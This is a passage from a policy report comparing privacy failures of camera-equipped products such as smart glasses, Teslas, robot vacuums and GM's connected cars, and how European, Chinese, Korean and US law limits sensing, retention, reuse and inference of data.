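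Less than two months after the story appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which said that 1,108 workers would lose their jobs. Meta said Sama's work had fallen below its standards, which Sama denies, and a Kenyan workers' group thinks Meta was punishing the staff for speaking out. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta, and Kenya's announced an investigation. Customers sued in a US federal court in March, and their lawyers extended the case on 31 August to bystanders who had never bought the glasses (Hong, *‘Feeding the beast’*, 2026). More than 70 people brought another suit in September, according to The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026). Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that two Democratic senators have also opened an inquiry. Meta disputes the allegations in the customers'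 suit, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

Requiring the explicit phrase again would have prevented many of the accidental pictures, and wearers would have lost only a little convenience. A limit on use could also have worked. Apple made human review of Siri conversations opt-in after a similar scandal in 2019. If Meta had done the same, reviewers would have seen pictures only from wearers who had agreed to human review, but the assistant would have improved more slowly.

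Tesla's experience is less encouraging for use rules. The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023) reports that nine former employees told Reuters that groups of staff had privately shared customers' recordings between 2019 and 2022. One video showed a naked man approaching a car. Another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle, and it spread around an office in San Mateo, California. Tesla asked owners for permission before collecting data, but the child had not agreed to be recorded. Tesla also told owners that the recordings were not linked to them or their vehicles, but seven former employees said their software could show where a recording came from, which might reveal where the owner lived.

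Managers sometimes cracked down on sharing in the open channels of the company's chat system, saying it broke company policy, but employees carried on in private chats. One former labeller said that the people who won promotion had shared a lot of funny material, so the office culture rewarded sharing despite the policy. Labellers could win the use of a company car for a day or two, and some winners were nervous about driving it because they knew how much it could record.

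Much of the recording had a sound engineering purpose. Teslas on Autopilot had trouble backing out of garages, so the company had staff label videos from inside garages, which also showed whatever the owners kept there. A ban on filming in garages would have protected those owners, but the cars would have kept running into garden hoses. Crash footage is even harder to give up, because engineers need to study crashes most. Tesla did stop receiving video from cars that were switched off, and it lost little by limiting perception in this way.

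The simplest improvement would have been to hide locations from labellers, who don't need an address to draw a box round a pedestrian. Tesla could also have blocked or logged screenshots, but that would have slowed honest work, because some former employees said the only sharing they saw was to ask colleagues for help. Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to ask why the company's policy and technical measures had failed. Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions.

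### Owners who film other people

Some harm doesn't involve an employee or contractor. Tesla's Sentry Mode records suspicious activity around a parked car and alerts the owner. In February 2023 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced that its investigation had found that cars had filmed passers-by without their knowledge. Katja Mur, a member of the authority's board, pointed out that an owner who parked in front of a window could spy on the people inside. The authority held the owners legally responsible for the recordings. It decided not to fine Tesla, which said it had made several changes, including headlights that pulse to warn people that the car may be recording.

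This failure happened at the sensing stage, because filming people through their own windows is already an intrusion. A rule that owners may use the footage only to report crimes would not stop the camera from filming the people inside, and hardly anyone could tell whether an owner obeyed it. A car that recorded only after someone touched it would film far fewer people, but it would miss a thief who walked round it first, and the owner paid partly for that footage.

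Camera glasses raise the same problem less visibly. Some people use them to film others secretly, including women in Kenya, according to MyJoyOnline. Meta's glasses alert people with a white light on the front of the frame that blinks during recording. Meta (2026) says that since the second generation the glasses have disabled the camera when they detect that the light is blocked, and that an update extends this to lights that have been tampered with or destroyed. The Next Web's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED* explains that wearers could still start recording and then cover the light with a finger. Meta fixed this with another update the same summer.

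Meta's glasses limit perception by requiring the camera's light to work before the camera will, and Meta has enforced this condition better over time. But the light helps only if the other person sees it, knows what it means and is able to object. Ireland's data protection regulator has said that nobody has demonstrated comprehensive field testing of the light as a form of notice, according to Irish Examiner's *Meta addresses privacy concerns regarding AI Glasses*. European critics also object that showing a light is not the same as getting consent. Meta's chief technology officer has suggested glasses with no camera, which would solve the problem completely but could not read a menu to a blind person.

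### Strangers on the live camera

In 2024 an attacker took over several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in different US cities within a few days. AI Incident Database's *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), which reproduces a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes how Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard what sounded like a broken-up radio signal from his robot. He opened the app and found that a stranger was using its live camera feed and remote control. The attacker then shouted abuse through the speaker. Another hacked robot chased its owners' dog.

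Ecovacs had protected the video with a four-digit PIN. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* recounts that researchers showed at a hacking conference in 2023 that the phone app checked the PIN but the robot and the server did not. Ecovacs told ABC it had resolved that flaw. The robot was also supposed to play a sound when someone used the camera, but that warning depended on software too, and Cyber Daily reports that the hacked machines stayed silent.

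Ecovacs also collects photos and audio from its vacuum cleaners to train its AI. A reader of Schneier (2024), *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, quotes a statement in which the company says it anonymises the data on the machine before uploading it. That might protect people whose data is stored for training, but it doesn't protect someone whose living room is being watched through a live feed.

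A flaw at another manufacturer, DJI, exposed far more homes, though apparently no one exploited it. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a video game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and found that his credentials also gave him access to the cameras, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 other robots in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he told the technology news site The Verge, which contacted DJI. The company issued a fix, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026).

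If a robot keeps no video, intruders have to attack homes one at a time, but only if no central server can access its camera. Azdoufal had access to live feeds, so he didn't need recordings. Deleting old recordings would therefore have changed little in either case, though deleting stored maps would have kept him from getting the floor plans.

Rules on data use would not have stopped the intruder in Minnesota, who was already breaking the law. Better security would have stopped both failures, and checking a PIN or an owner's identity on the server takes very little work. A manufacturer that did not trust its security could remove remote viewing. Owners could no longer check on a pet from the office, but the vacuum cleaner would clean just as well. A lens shutter would help less, because the robot has to open it whenever it cleans and the microphone would still work.

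### Driving records that reached insurers

General Motors (GM) provides the best case for regulating how data is used. Its cars sent the company records of where and how people drove. The data included every instance of hard braking, late-night driving and speeding, according to the law firm Hunton's account of a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. GM allegedly sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, which put it into reports on individuals that insurers used to set rates and refuse cover. Drivers had signed up for GM's OnStar service and its Smart Driver feature through what the commission called a misleading enrolment process.

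A refusal of insurance is what PCAST meant by a use event, and it is the clearest one among these incidents. The sensing was also hard to avoid, because a car has to measure its own speed and braking to control the wheels, and OnStar needs the car's location to send help after a crash. A perception limit strict enough to keep these facts from insurers would have made the car less safe.

GM ended Smart Driver less than two months after the New York Times exposed its sales of drivers' data, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). The FTC announced its complaint in January 2025 and later approved the final order 2–0. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) dates the announcement of the final order to 14 January 2026. The order bars GM from disclosing location or driving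 behaviour to consumer reporting agencies for five years, so the ban should end in early 2031.

The order's other duties last for 20 years. GM must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as giving a location to emergency services. It must let customers ask for a copy of their data and for its deletion. It must also let drivers opt out of the collection of location and driving data, with limited exceptions, and switch off precise location tracking if their car has the necessary technology.

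A ban on selling to these agencies would have prevented the insurers' decisions with almost no effect on how the cars worked. GM would have lost revenue, and careful drivers might have missed a discount. But the commission went beyond restricting use, and several duties in its order restrict collection. The brakes need data about a hard stop the moment it happens, but GM doesn't necessarily need a record of it on a server. GM could have coached drivers using data that never left the car, and then it would have had no data to sell. The case is therefore strong evidence against limits on sensing and weaker evidence against limits on sending data elsewhere.

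The use rule also came late. Insurers had already acted on the data, and the programme had ended because of a newspaper investigation well before the order was issued.

### Comparing the limits

The table gives a judgement on each kind of limit. "Partly" means the limit would have prevented some of the harm or made it less likely. The last column lists the change that seems to offer the most protection relative to its drawbacks.

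| Incident | Stage that failed | Perception limit | Retention limit | Use rule | Better security | Most promising change, and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba test images | Sending elsewhere | Partly | No | No, one already applied | Partly | Mask people before upload; the training images have gaps |
| Reviewers of Meta glasses | Sensing, then reusing | Partly | No | Mostly, if review were opt-in | No, reviewers had permission | Explicit phrase and opt-in review; less convenience, slower improvement |
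| Clips shared by Tesla staff | Reusing | Partly | No | No, one already applied | Partly | Hide locations and control copying; labellers cooperate more slowly |
| Tesla Sentry Mode | Sensing | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Record only on contact; less evidence against thieves |
| Secret filming with glasses | Sensing | Partly, or fully with no camera | No | No | Partly | Camera that fails without its light; some bystanders still won't notice |
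| Ecovacs intrusions | Sending elsewhere | Partly | No | No | Yes | Proper access checks; very little |
| DJI flaw | Sending elsewhere | Partly | Partly, for stored maps | No | Yes | Proper access checks; very little |
| GM driving data | Sending elsewhere | No | Partly | Yes | No | Ban on sale to reporting agencies; lost revenue |

Retention limits would have prevented surprisingly few of these incidents, given that Brookman and Hans considered deletion almost certainly the best internal control. In most of them, someone watched live, or saw or copied the data while the product was still using it. Deletion protects people when a thief breaks into an old archive or a company finds a new use for one, and neither event is on this list.

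Use rules have a mixed record because a rule addressed to an organisation is easier to enforce than one that depends on everyone with access obeying it. GM's management decided to sell driving data and did so through contracts with a few identifiable buyers, so a regulator could forbid the sales with a simple rule. Tesla's rule had to govern what hundreds of labellers did in private chats with recordings they were allowed to open. Police officers who can search licence plate databases pose a similar difficulty.

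Perception limits would have helped to some degree in seven of the eight cases, but the table slightly overstates their value, because a mask or a trigger phrase is easy to think of after the event, when everyone knows which part of the picture was sensitive. Meta did blur faces, but it didn't blur bodies or bank cards well enough to satisfy the people who had to look at them. The limits also vary greatly in how disruptive they are. Going back to an explicit phrase would barely inconvenience a wearer, while masking crash victims might hide what an engineer needs to see.

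### Incidents that never come to light

All eight cases became public because someone disclosed them, went looking for them or found them by chance. MIT Technology Review learned of the Roomba images because someone passed on the screenshots, and its interviews suggested that other images had probably leaked too. Reuters contacted more than 300 former Tesla employees, and just over a dozen agreed to answer questions. Reuters could not obtain any of the clips or find out how common the sharing had been. Nobody can calculate from such cases how often each kind of limit fails.

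The list is also skewed towards harm that makes a good story. Reporters cover nudity and shouting vacuum cleaners more readily than a company training a model on old recordings. A list of failures also wouldn't normally include lawful access, because there is no incident to report when everyone follows the rules. Yet police who obtain a robotaxi's footage with a valid warrant may learn a great deal about the people on a street, and a remote operator who looks through a humanoid robot's cameras to help it load a dishwasher may learn a great deal about the people in the home.

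Cases where a limit worked are also missing, because newspapers don't report that a vacuum cleaner without a camera took no photographs, or that an employee obeyed a confidentiality clause. Leaving out the employees who comply makes rules about how data is used look less reliable, though they may work on most days in most offices.

Hidden misuse probably biases the comparison in the other direction. When an employee breaks a use rule by looking at a recording and tells nobody, the person recorded doesn't know to complain. The employee could not have looked if the machine had never made the recording. Swenson discovered the intruder because he heard a noise and opened the app. The camera's warning sound had not played, so if the intruder had kept quiet, Swenson might never have known that anyone was watching.

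## Does the law restrict sensing, keeping, inferring or acting?

A guest in a home with a robot has no contract with the manufacturer and usually can't find out what happened to the video. The law can protect her only by regulating what someone else does at one or more of the six stages. When sorted by stage, the laws of Europe, China, South Korea and the United States look more alike than they are reputed to be. Hardly any of them ban cameras. Most let a machine sense what it needs for its task and press operators, often in vague terms, to keep and send less data. The outright bans mostly cover particular uses of the images by companies or police forces.

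### Sensing

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission adds that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. A camera on a robot vacuum might fail that test if the vacuum only has to avoid walls, but would probably pass if it has to avoid socks and cables. The manufacturer chooses the purpose, so it has much influence over how strict the limit is.

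Safety law favours sensing in machines that work near people. CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI*, a law firm's guide from July 2026, explains that product safety rules require a robot's maker to manage the risk of hitting someone. Minimisation therefore can't simply mean "no camera", and the question becomes at what resolution, for how long, on which chip and in what form the robot may sense. Older factory robots avoided the problem because their laser scanners reported only whether something had entered the protected zone. CMS also warns that lidar data isn't necessarily anonymous, because a cloud of distance points can show a person's silhouette and gait.

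Article 25, headed *Data protection by design and by default*, makes minimisation a duty of the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process data. The controller must build the data protection principles into its systems, taking account of cost and "the state of the art". By default it may process only the data each purpose needs, which limits how much it collects, how long it stores the data and who can access it. The reference to the state of the art makes the duty stricter as technology improves. Some sensor chips can already report that a person is two metres away without passing on the picture, and CMS thinks this affects what the law can expect of those who don't use them.

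The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* that the Article 25 duty binds every controller, whatever its size. But a manufacturer that sells a robot and never receives its data generally isn't a controller, and the GDPR exempts people who use a device for purely personal activities at home. If all the video stays on a home robot, Article 25 may bind nobody, and a guest who objects to being filmed would have to rely on other laws.

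The board's guidelines on connected vehicles, finalised in 2021, are more specific. They tell manufacturers to process data inside the vehicle wherever possible and to collect location only when absolutely necessary. A function that only has to detect whether the car is moving can use a gyroscope instead. Location tracking should start when the driver opens a feature that needs it, not when the engine starts. An insurer that prices by driving style should receive a score rather than the raw record. This would have kept GM's hard-braking data from insurers while still allowing a discount. The guidelines leave out dashcams and parking cameras because the law on filming public places varies between member states, so they protect drivers much more than pedestrians.

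China's provisions on automotive data security, in force since October 2021, set out four principles. Companies should process data in the car unless they really need to send it out, and should collect nothing unless the driver chooses otherwise. They should match the range and resolution of cameras and radar to the function, and mask or anonymise data as far as possible. The third principle limits perception itself, which few other laws do. However, the state only "advocates" these principles.

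A firmer rule in the same provisions covers bystanders. A car may film people outside it for safe driving even when the company cannot get their consent, but if the company then sends the footage out of the vehicle, it must anonymise it, for example by deleting the frames or masking the faces.

South Korea comes closest to regulating the camera itself. Article 25-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act, in force since September 2023, covers cameras that people wear, carry or mount on moving objects, so it applies to smart glasses, drones, delivery robots and cars. A business may use one to film people in public places only if it has an ordinary legal ground, such as consent, or if it has made the filming obvious and the person has not refused. It must announce the filming with a light, a sound or a sign. It may not film inside public toilets, bathhouses or changing rooms, except in cases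 such as a rescue.

The ban on filming in changing rooms is precise, and it applies before anyone has a picture to misuse. It does not cover a bathroom at home, where a Roomba photographed a woman on the toilet. The rule for streets is weaker because it treats people who don't object as having agreed to be filmed. A pedestrian who sees a light on a delivery robot may not know that she can refuse to be filmed, or whom to tell.

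### The enforcement record on sensing

Regulators tend to punish missing notices and paperwork rather than the filming itself, as a German case against Volkswagen illustrates. In 2019 Austrian police stopped a test car near Salzburg and noticed odd attachments, which turned out to be cameras filming traffic to test a driver assistance system. The data protection authority of Lower Saxony learned of the case only through this stop. In 2022 it fined Volkswagen €1.1 million because the car carried no sign about the filming, the company had no proper contract with the firm doing the driving, and it had not assessed the risks or documented its safeguards properly. The authority did not object to the research drives themselves, and Volkswagen could have filmed the same pedestrians legally with a magnetic sign on the car and the required contract, risk assessment and documentation.

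Regulators have imposed much larger fines under Article 25. In 2022 the Irish commission fined Meta €265 million under that article alone, after outsiders had used Facebook's contact and search tools to harvest users' details. That case concerned default settings on a website, which an investigator can inspect, but to show that a robot's camera is sharper than necessary, a regulator has to argue with the manufacturer's engineers about what the robot needs. The maximum fine for breaching Article 25 (€10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher) is also half the maximum for breaching the basic principles.

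Workers in Germany have a more direct remedy. According to CMS, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say over any device that is objectively suitable for monitoring behaviour or performance. A warehouse robot that logs everyone's routes typically qualifies, and the council does not have to prove that a manager has looked at the logs. CMS calls introducing the robot without consulting the council an avoidable risk. Unusually, the people affected by the sensor can bargain over it before the employer switches it on.

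The Chinese principles have had some effect through product testing. In April 2024, China's carmakers' association and a national cybersecurity body reported that 76 models from six companies, including Tesla and BYD, met four requirements drawn from the 2021 provisions. The requirements include collecting no cabin data by default and masking faces in exterior video. A published list gives manufacturers a commercial reason to comply, but a test of a model does not cover later software updates. In South Korea, a business that films in a prohibited place faces an administrative fine of up to 50 million won (about $35,000), which is small for a robot manufacturer.

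### Keeping

Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. A 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice shows what that means for a moving camera. A driver's dashcam had recorded his whole journey before a collision. The court held that continuous recording without a specific reason broke data protection law, but suggested that a short loop which saves footage only after an impact could be lawful. CMS applies the ruling to robots and concludes that a robot may see in order to navigate but may not retain everything it sees.

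The court nevertheless admitted the footage as evidence, because the driver's interest in proving his case outweighed the other driver's interest in privacy. That was probably fair to him, but it means that someone who records too much can still benefit from the recording unless a regulator separately fines them.

Robot engineers commonly log complete sensor recordings, which CMS describes as indispensable for finding faults but also as a comprehensive record of the robot's workplace. Companies also have growing legal reasons to keep data. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, and new product liability rules give manufacturers a reason to preserve evidence. A company can cite these rules when a regulator asks why it has kept old video. CMS recommends selective logging, masking before storage and different deletion periods for different data. These measures are sensible,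 but they leave the company to decide most of the deletion periods.

Retention rules are easier to enforce when they protect a defined group. US law forbids online services from keeping children's personal information for longer than reasonably necessary. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had broken children's privacy law, partly by indefinitely keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers. The government could use Amazon's retention practice as evidence without having to show that anyone had listened to a particular child.

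### Training on home video, step by step

European law is most detailed and least predictable on the reuse of data. Suppose a firm sells a household robot in the EU. Its privacy notice says that the robot uploads short video clips so that engineers can diagnose faults. The firm now wants to train a model on two years of these clips.

The first legal question is who is responsible. A manufacturer that handles video for a business customer, such as a hotel, may be only a processor acting on the hotel's instructions. According to CMS, the manufacturer becomes a controller once it uses the video for its own purposes, including training. With a consumer robot, the manufacturer is usually the controller from the start.

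Next, the firm has to check whether it already stated training as a purpose. Article 5(1)(b) requires "specified" purposes, and European regulators have long considered phrases like "improving users' experience" too vague. Fault diagnosis is specific and doesn't cover training on the clips, so training is a new purpose.

The firm could avoid the compatibility test by asking for consent, but the owner cannot consent for guests. It could also describe the work as scientific research, which the GDPR presumes to be compatible if there are safeguards. Academic research on falls would have a good claim to that description, unlike routine product development. The Commission's 2025 reform proposal included a change to the definition of scientific research, but the member states removed it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

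Otherwise, Article 6(4) applies. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* lists the provision's five factors and says there is little further guidance. The result depends heavily on what the firm plans to do, as two versions of the plan show.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | Masked, floor-level clips, to help the same robot avoid obstacles | Full clips, to train a humanoid that the firm will sell later |
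|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close: both concern why the robot bumps into things | Weak: the owner's faults have nothing to do with a new product |
| Context and relationship | Owners might expect it; guests have no relationship with the firm | Few owners would expect it, and no guests |
| Nature of the data | Mostly floors, feet and furniture | Bedrooms, children, medicine, perhaps signs of religion |
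| Consequences for people | Small if the masking works | Strangers may label the clips, and the model may reproduce parts of them |
| Safeguards | Masking before upload, early deletion | Contracts and access controls after upload |

The first plan probably passes and the second probably fails. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice required a "concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and respect for people's legitimate expectations. The full clips meet neither requirement. But Article 6(4) doesn't weight its factors and allows others to be considered, so competent lawyers could disagree about a plan between these two, such as using masked clips of whole rooms for the humanoid. The firm also applies the test itself and usually doesn't show anyone the result.

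Article 9 further restricts the processing of some clips. It prohibits processing data on health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies. In a 2022 case about the published name of an official's partner, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition also covers data from which someone could deduce such facts. The medicine-fetching robot's log might well be covered, which would give it protection close to what Nissenbaum suggested for such data. But every home contains clues to someone's health or beliefs, and applying the ruling to all of them would make it hard to run a home robot with cloud storage.

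A firm that has trained a model on the data may still have duties to the people filmed. CMS points out that, under a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a trained model is not automatically anonymous. If someone can extract personal data from the model, the GDPR still applies to it, including people's right to have their data erased, although there is no easy way to remove one person's data from a trained model.

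### Europe's plan for AI training

Since November 2025 the EU has been debating the Digital Omnibus, a reform that would make training AI easier. The Commission's proposed Article 88c would let companies rely on "legitimate interest", an existing legal ground, when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. A company that relies on this ground needs no consent but has to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected.

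The EU member states first opposed the new article on AI's use of personal data, then accepted a version of it. Agence Europe reported their opposition in April 2026 in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later the language was back in a draft, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the idea as Article 88bis.

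Under the main terms reported in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, companies could use legitimate interest as a legal ground for AI, and people would have a right to object whatever ground a company relied on. Training sets could contain sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate before anything changes.

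Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the article would change. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the campaign group led by Max Schrems, calls it "digital expropriation" and says it would automatically treat AI companies' interests as overriding, even for data that people typed decades ago. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* had argued that the Commission's version kept the balancing test and created no presumption in favour of AI, and KIberblick reads the Council's text the same way. This reading fits the text better, because the article refers to a legal ground that includes the balancing test. But noyb is right that the added safeguards would apply anyway, and a right to object is of little use to a guest who does not know that a robot filmed her.

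The reports differ on how Germany voted. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia opposed the package, while noyb says the AI article passed with German support. Both may be right if Germany backed that article but objected to others. Its known objections concerned cookies and trade secrets.

For the robot firm, the reform would mainly settle which legal ground it can use. The firm would still have to justify training a humanoid on clips gathered to diagnose faults, unless the final text also changes the compatibility test. Two less prominent changes could matter as much. Pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it, so the firm might be able to sell masked clips to a laboratory without the GDPR covering the laboratory's use of them. Companies would also have 96 hours instead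 of 72 to report a data breach to the regulator, and would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, so regulators would hear about fewer incidents like those with the vacuum cleaners.

South Korea has relaxed the same limit case by case. Its privacy regulator has let some developers of delivery robots and self-driving cars train their systems on unblurred video in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised exemption with extra security conditions. Developers wanted unblurred video because blurring a pedestrian's face removes cues, such as gaze direction, that help predict whether the person will step into the road.

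### Penalties for reuse

Anyone whose data a company has misused can complain to a European regulator or sue, and groups such as noyb can do so on their behalf. The company has to show that it complied, which helps a complainant who knows that something has happened, but people at home can't see when a company uses their data for training. To win compensation, a person also has to show actual damage. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that distress can be enough but that a breach of the rules alone is not.

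The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has to prove that a company misled people, or caused them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. Individuals cannot sue under that law, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

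Even so, the FTC has made companies delete models built from users' data, a remedy that suits AI better than a fine. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. The risk of losing a model gives companies less reason to train it before getting permission to use the data. But both cases ended in settlements that, like the GM order, bind only the companies involved.

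About twenty US states have general privacy laws, many of which rely on notices and opt-outs. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, instead limits the data a company collects to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product the consumer requested. This limit is stricter than the GDPR's in one respect, because a company cannot widen it by announcing another purpose. A passer-by has requested nothing from a delivery robot, so on a literal reading the company could not collect her data at all. The state's attorney general enforces the law and will have to decide how literally to read it.

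### Inferring and acting

The EU's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, goes further than the GDPR for a short list of uses. Article 5 prohibits AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not stop a warehouse robot from filming a worker to avoid hitting her, even if the images show her frowning. But the employer breaks the law if it uses AI to infer from those images that she is angry.

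The Act targets a particular inference in a particular place. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, so a lorry may monitor its driver for drowsiness. Under European Commission guidelines, a call centre may use voice to track its customers' anger but not its employees'. The ban also applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. It doesn't cover a software agent that infers low morale from the wording of a worker's emails alone, although the worker would probably find this just as intrusive.

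The Act also prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, such as matching the faces of people in a crowd against a database while they are still there. Police may do it only where "strictly necessary" for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They also need national legislation that permits it and authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours.

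This ban also allows cameras to stay up, since it covers only live searches by police. Police who run the same search on yesterday's recordings face different and lighter rules, and a shop that scans its customers' faces has to comply with the GDPR but not with this ban. A robotaxi may film a demonstration from beginning to end. If the police obtain the footage the next morning, they can search for the same people under the lighter rules because the search is no longer live.

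Another ban forbids companies to scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage to build facial recognition databases. This comes closer to restricting collection, and it protects against a use the camera's owner may never have intended, but it applies when someone gathers the pictures into a database, after the cameras have taken them.

Amendments adopted in 2026 delayed some duties but left this structure in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says they maintain the law's main provisions. *EU AI Act implementation*, from the research project ALFIE, says the amendments also extended the restrictions to non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material.

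A company that breaks one of the original bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, more than the maximum fine under the GDPR. Authorities have been able to impose these fines only since August 2025, so there is little enforcement record to judge. Anyone can complain to the national authority, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. Violations will be difficult to prove because the bans depend on what the software does. A lawful classroom camera looks the same to students as an unlawful one, and only someone with access to the software can tell them apart.

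Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The Act is worded as a limit on collection, but it excludes photographs, so in practice it restricts inferring. A robot may film people in Illinois without a release as long as it does not compute their faceprints. A separate Illinois law governs what police may do with licence plate data.

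Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, people can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one, and the state's supreme court decided in 2019 that they can do so without showing any other injury. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo tags. Since 2024 a plaintiff can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company, which has reduced the sums at stake. The law has also led Sony not to sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, because Aibo recognises the faces of people in the household.

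Government enforcement can also get such results. In Texas only the attorney general can enforce the biometric law, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion. Both laws are triggered by an act that a court can identify, since a company's engineers can testify about whether it computed a faceprint without permission. No one has to decide how much data a robot "needs" or whether two purposes are compatible. But such a law covers only the technique it names. A faceprint law may not cover software that recognises a man by his walk, and it does not cover a log of trips to the medicine cupboard.

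US regulators can also restrict acting on an inference. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff followed or confronted customers it had wrongly matched. In 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The FTC had evidence of thousands of false matches and of people humiliated in shops. PCAST wanted regulators to concentrate on this kind of use. The case was strong because the harm was visible, but the ban came only after customers had been confronted.

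Europe's closest general rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which, with some exceptions, gives people a right not to face fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a driving score computed by a car if an insurer relied on it to refuse cover. The article does not cover most of what robots do, because actions such as steering around a guest have no legal or similarly serious effect.

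### From data compliance to contextual compliance

In August 2026 two legal scholars proposed that China reorganise its rules for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that sense and act in the physical world. China has no statute on privacy in such machines, and no Chinese court has yet issued a final judgment finding that one of them caused a privacy violation. The scholars argue that existing law amounts to "data compliance", a fixed set of duties built around notice and consent. They propose replacing it with "contextual compliance", which draws on Nissenbaum's theory and depends on whether a flow of data fits the robot's setting.

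They want the law to rely less on consent, because people cannot keep track of a machine that senses continuously and may agree to things because it seems friendly. A robot's purposes for using data would have to be reassessed when it moves from a home to a clinic or learns something that makes a new use possible. Necessity would depend on the task. A companion robot on a security patrol might need to film a bedroom, but the same filming would no longer be justified if the robot were also studying the household to recommend products.

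Under the proposals, a manufacturer would file a separate privacy assessment for each intended setting before selling a robot, and independent experts would review products for homes and hospitals. National standards for home robots might cap camera resolution at 1080p and retention at seven days, and require the robot to process biometric data locally. If a robot's data collection in a given setting seriously departed from what people could expect there, courts would presume a defect unless the manufacturer proved otherwise.

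The reversed burden of proof is probably the most valuable part, since a manufacturer can inspect a robot's software and a guest cannot. It would build on existing enforcement, as Chinese prosecutors can already bring public interest cases over personal data. In Chongqing, without any resident having to prove a loss, they found that a housing compound's facial recognition system held more than 100,000 records, including children's records kept without their guardians' consent.

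The numerical limits are easy to test, but some protect little. A 1080p camera can recognise a face across a living room, so the cap would reduce detail without hiding anyone's identity. A seven-day limit would have prevented neither the Roomba leak nor the Ecovacs intrusions. The flexible part is hard to test. In the security patrol example, the two kinds of filming differ only in what happens to the pictures, so an inspector in the bedroom could not tell them apart. And if the purpose of the data may change with the setting, a manufacturer accused of breaking a purpose limit can answer that the setting had changed. The proposal does require a fresh assessment when that happens, but a robot that moves between a kitchen and a sickroom several times a day would need software to detect each change, which would require monitoring the household closely.

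## How can a machine be made to perceive less, and what does that cost?

Article 25 of the GDPR ties a company's duties to the state of the art, so what a regulator can demand of a robot's camera depends partly on what engineers can build. Engineers can limit what the robot perceives at several points between the light reaching the camera and the program that uses the image. A limit close to the sensor is usually easy to state and hard to undo, because a picture that the machine never took cannot leak, but it removes useful information along with the private. Later limits can be more selective, but they rely on software to recognise what is private and on nobody changing that software.

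### Missing sensors, shutters and switches

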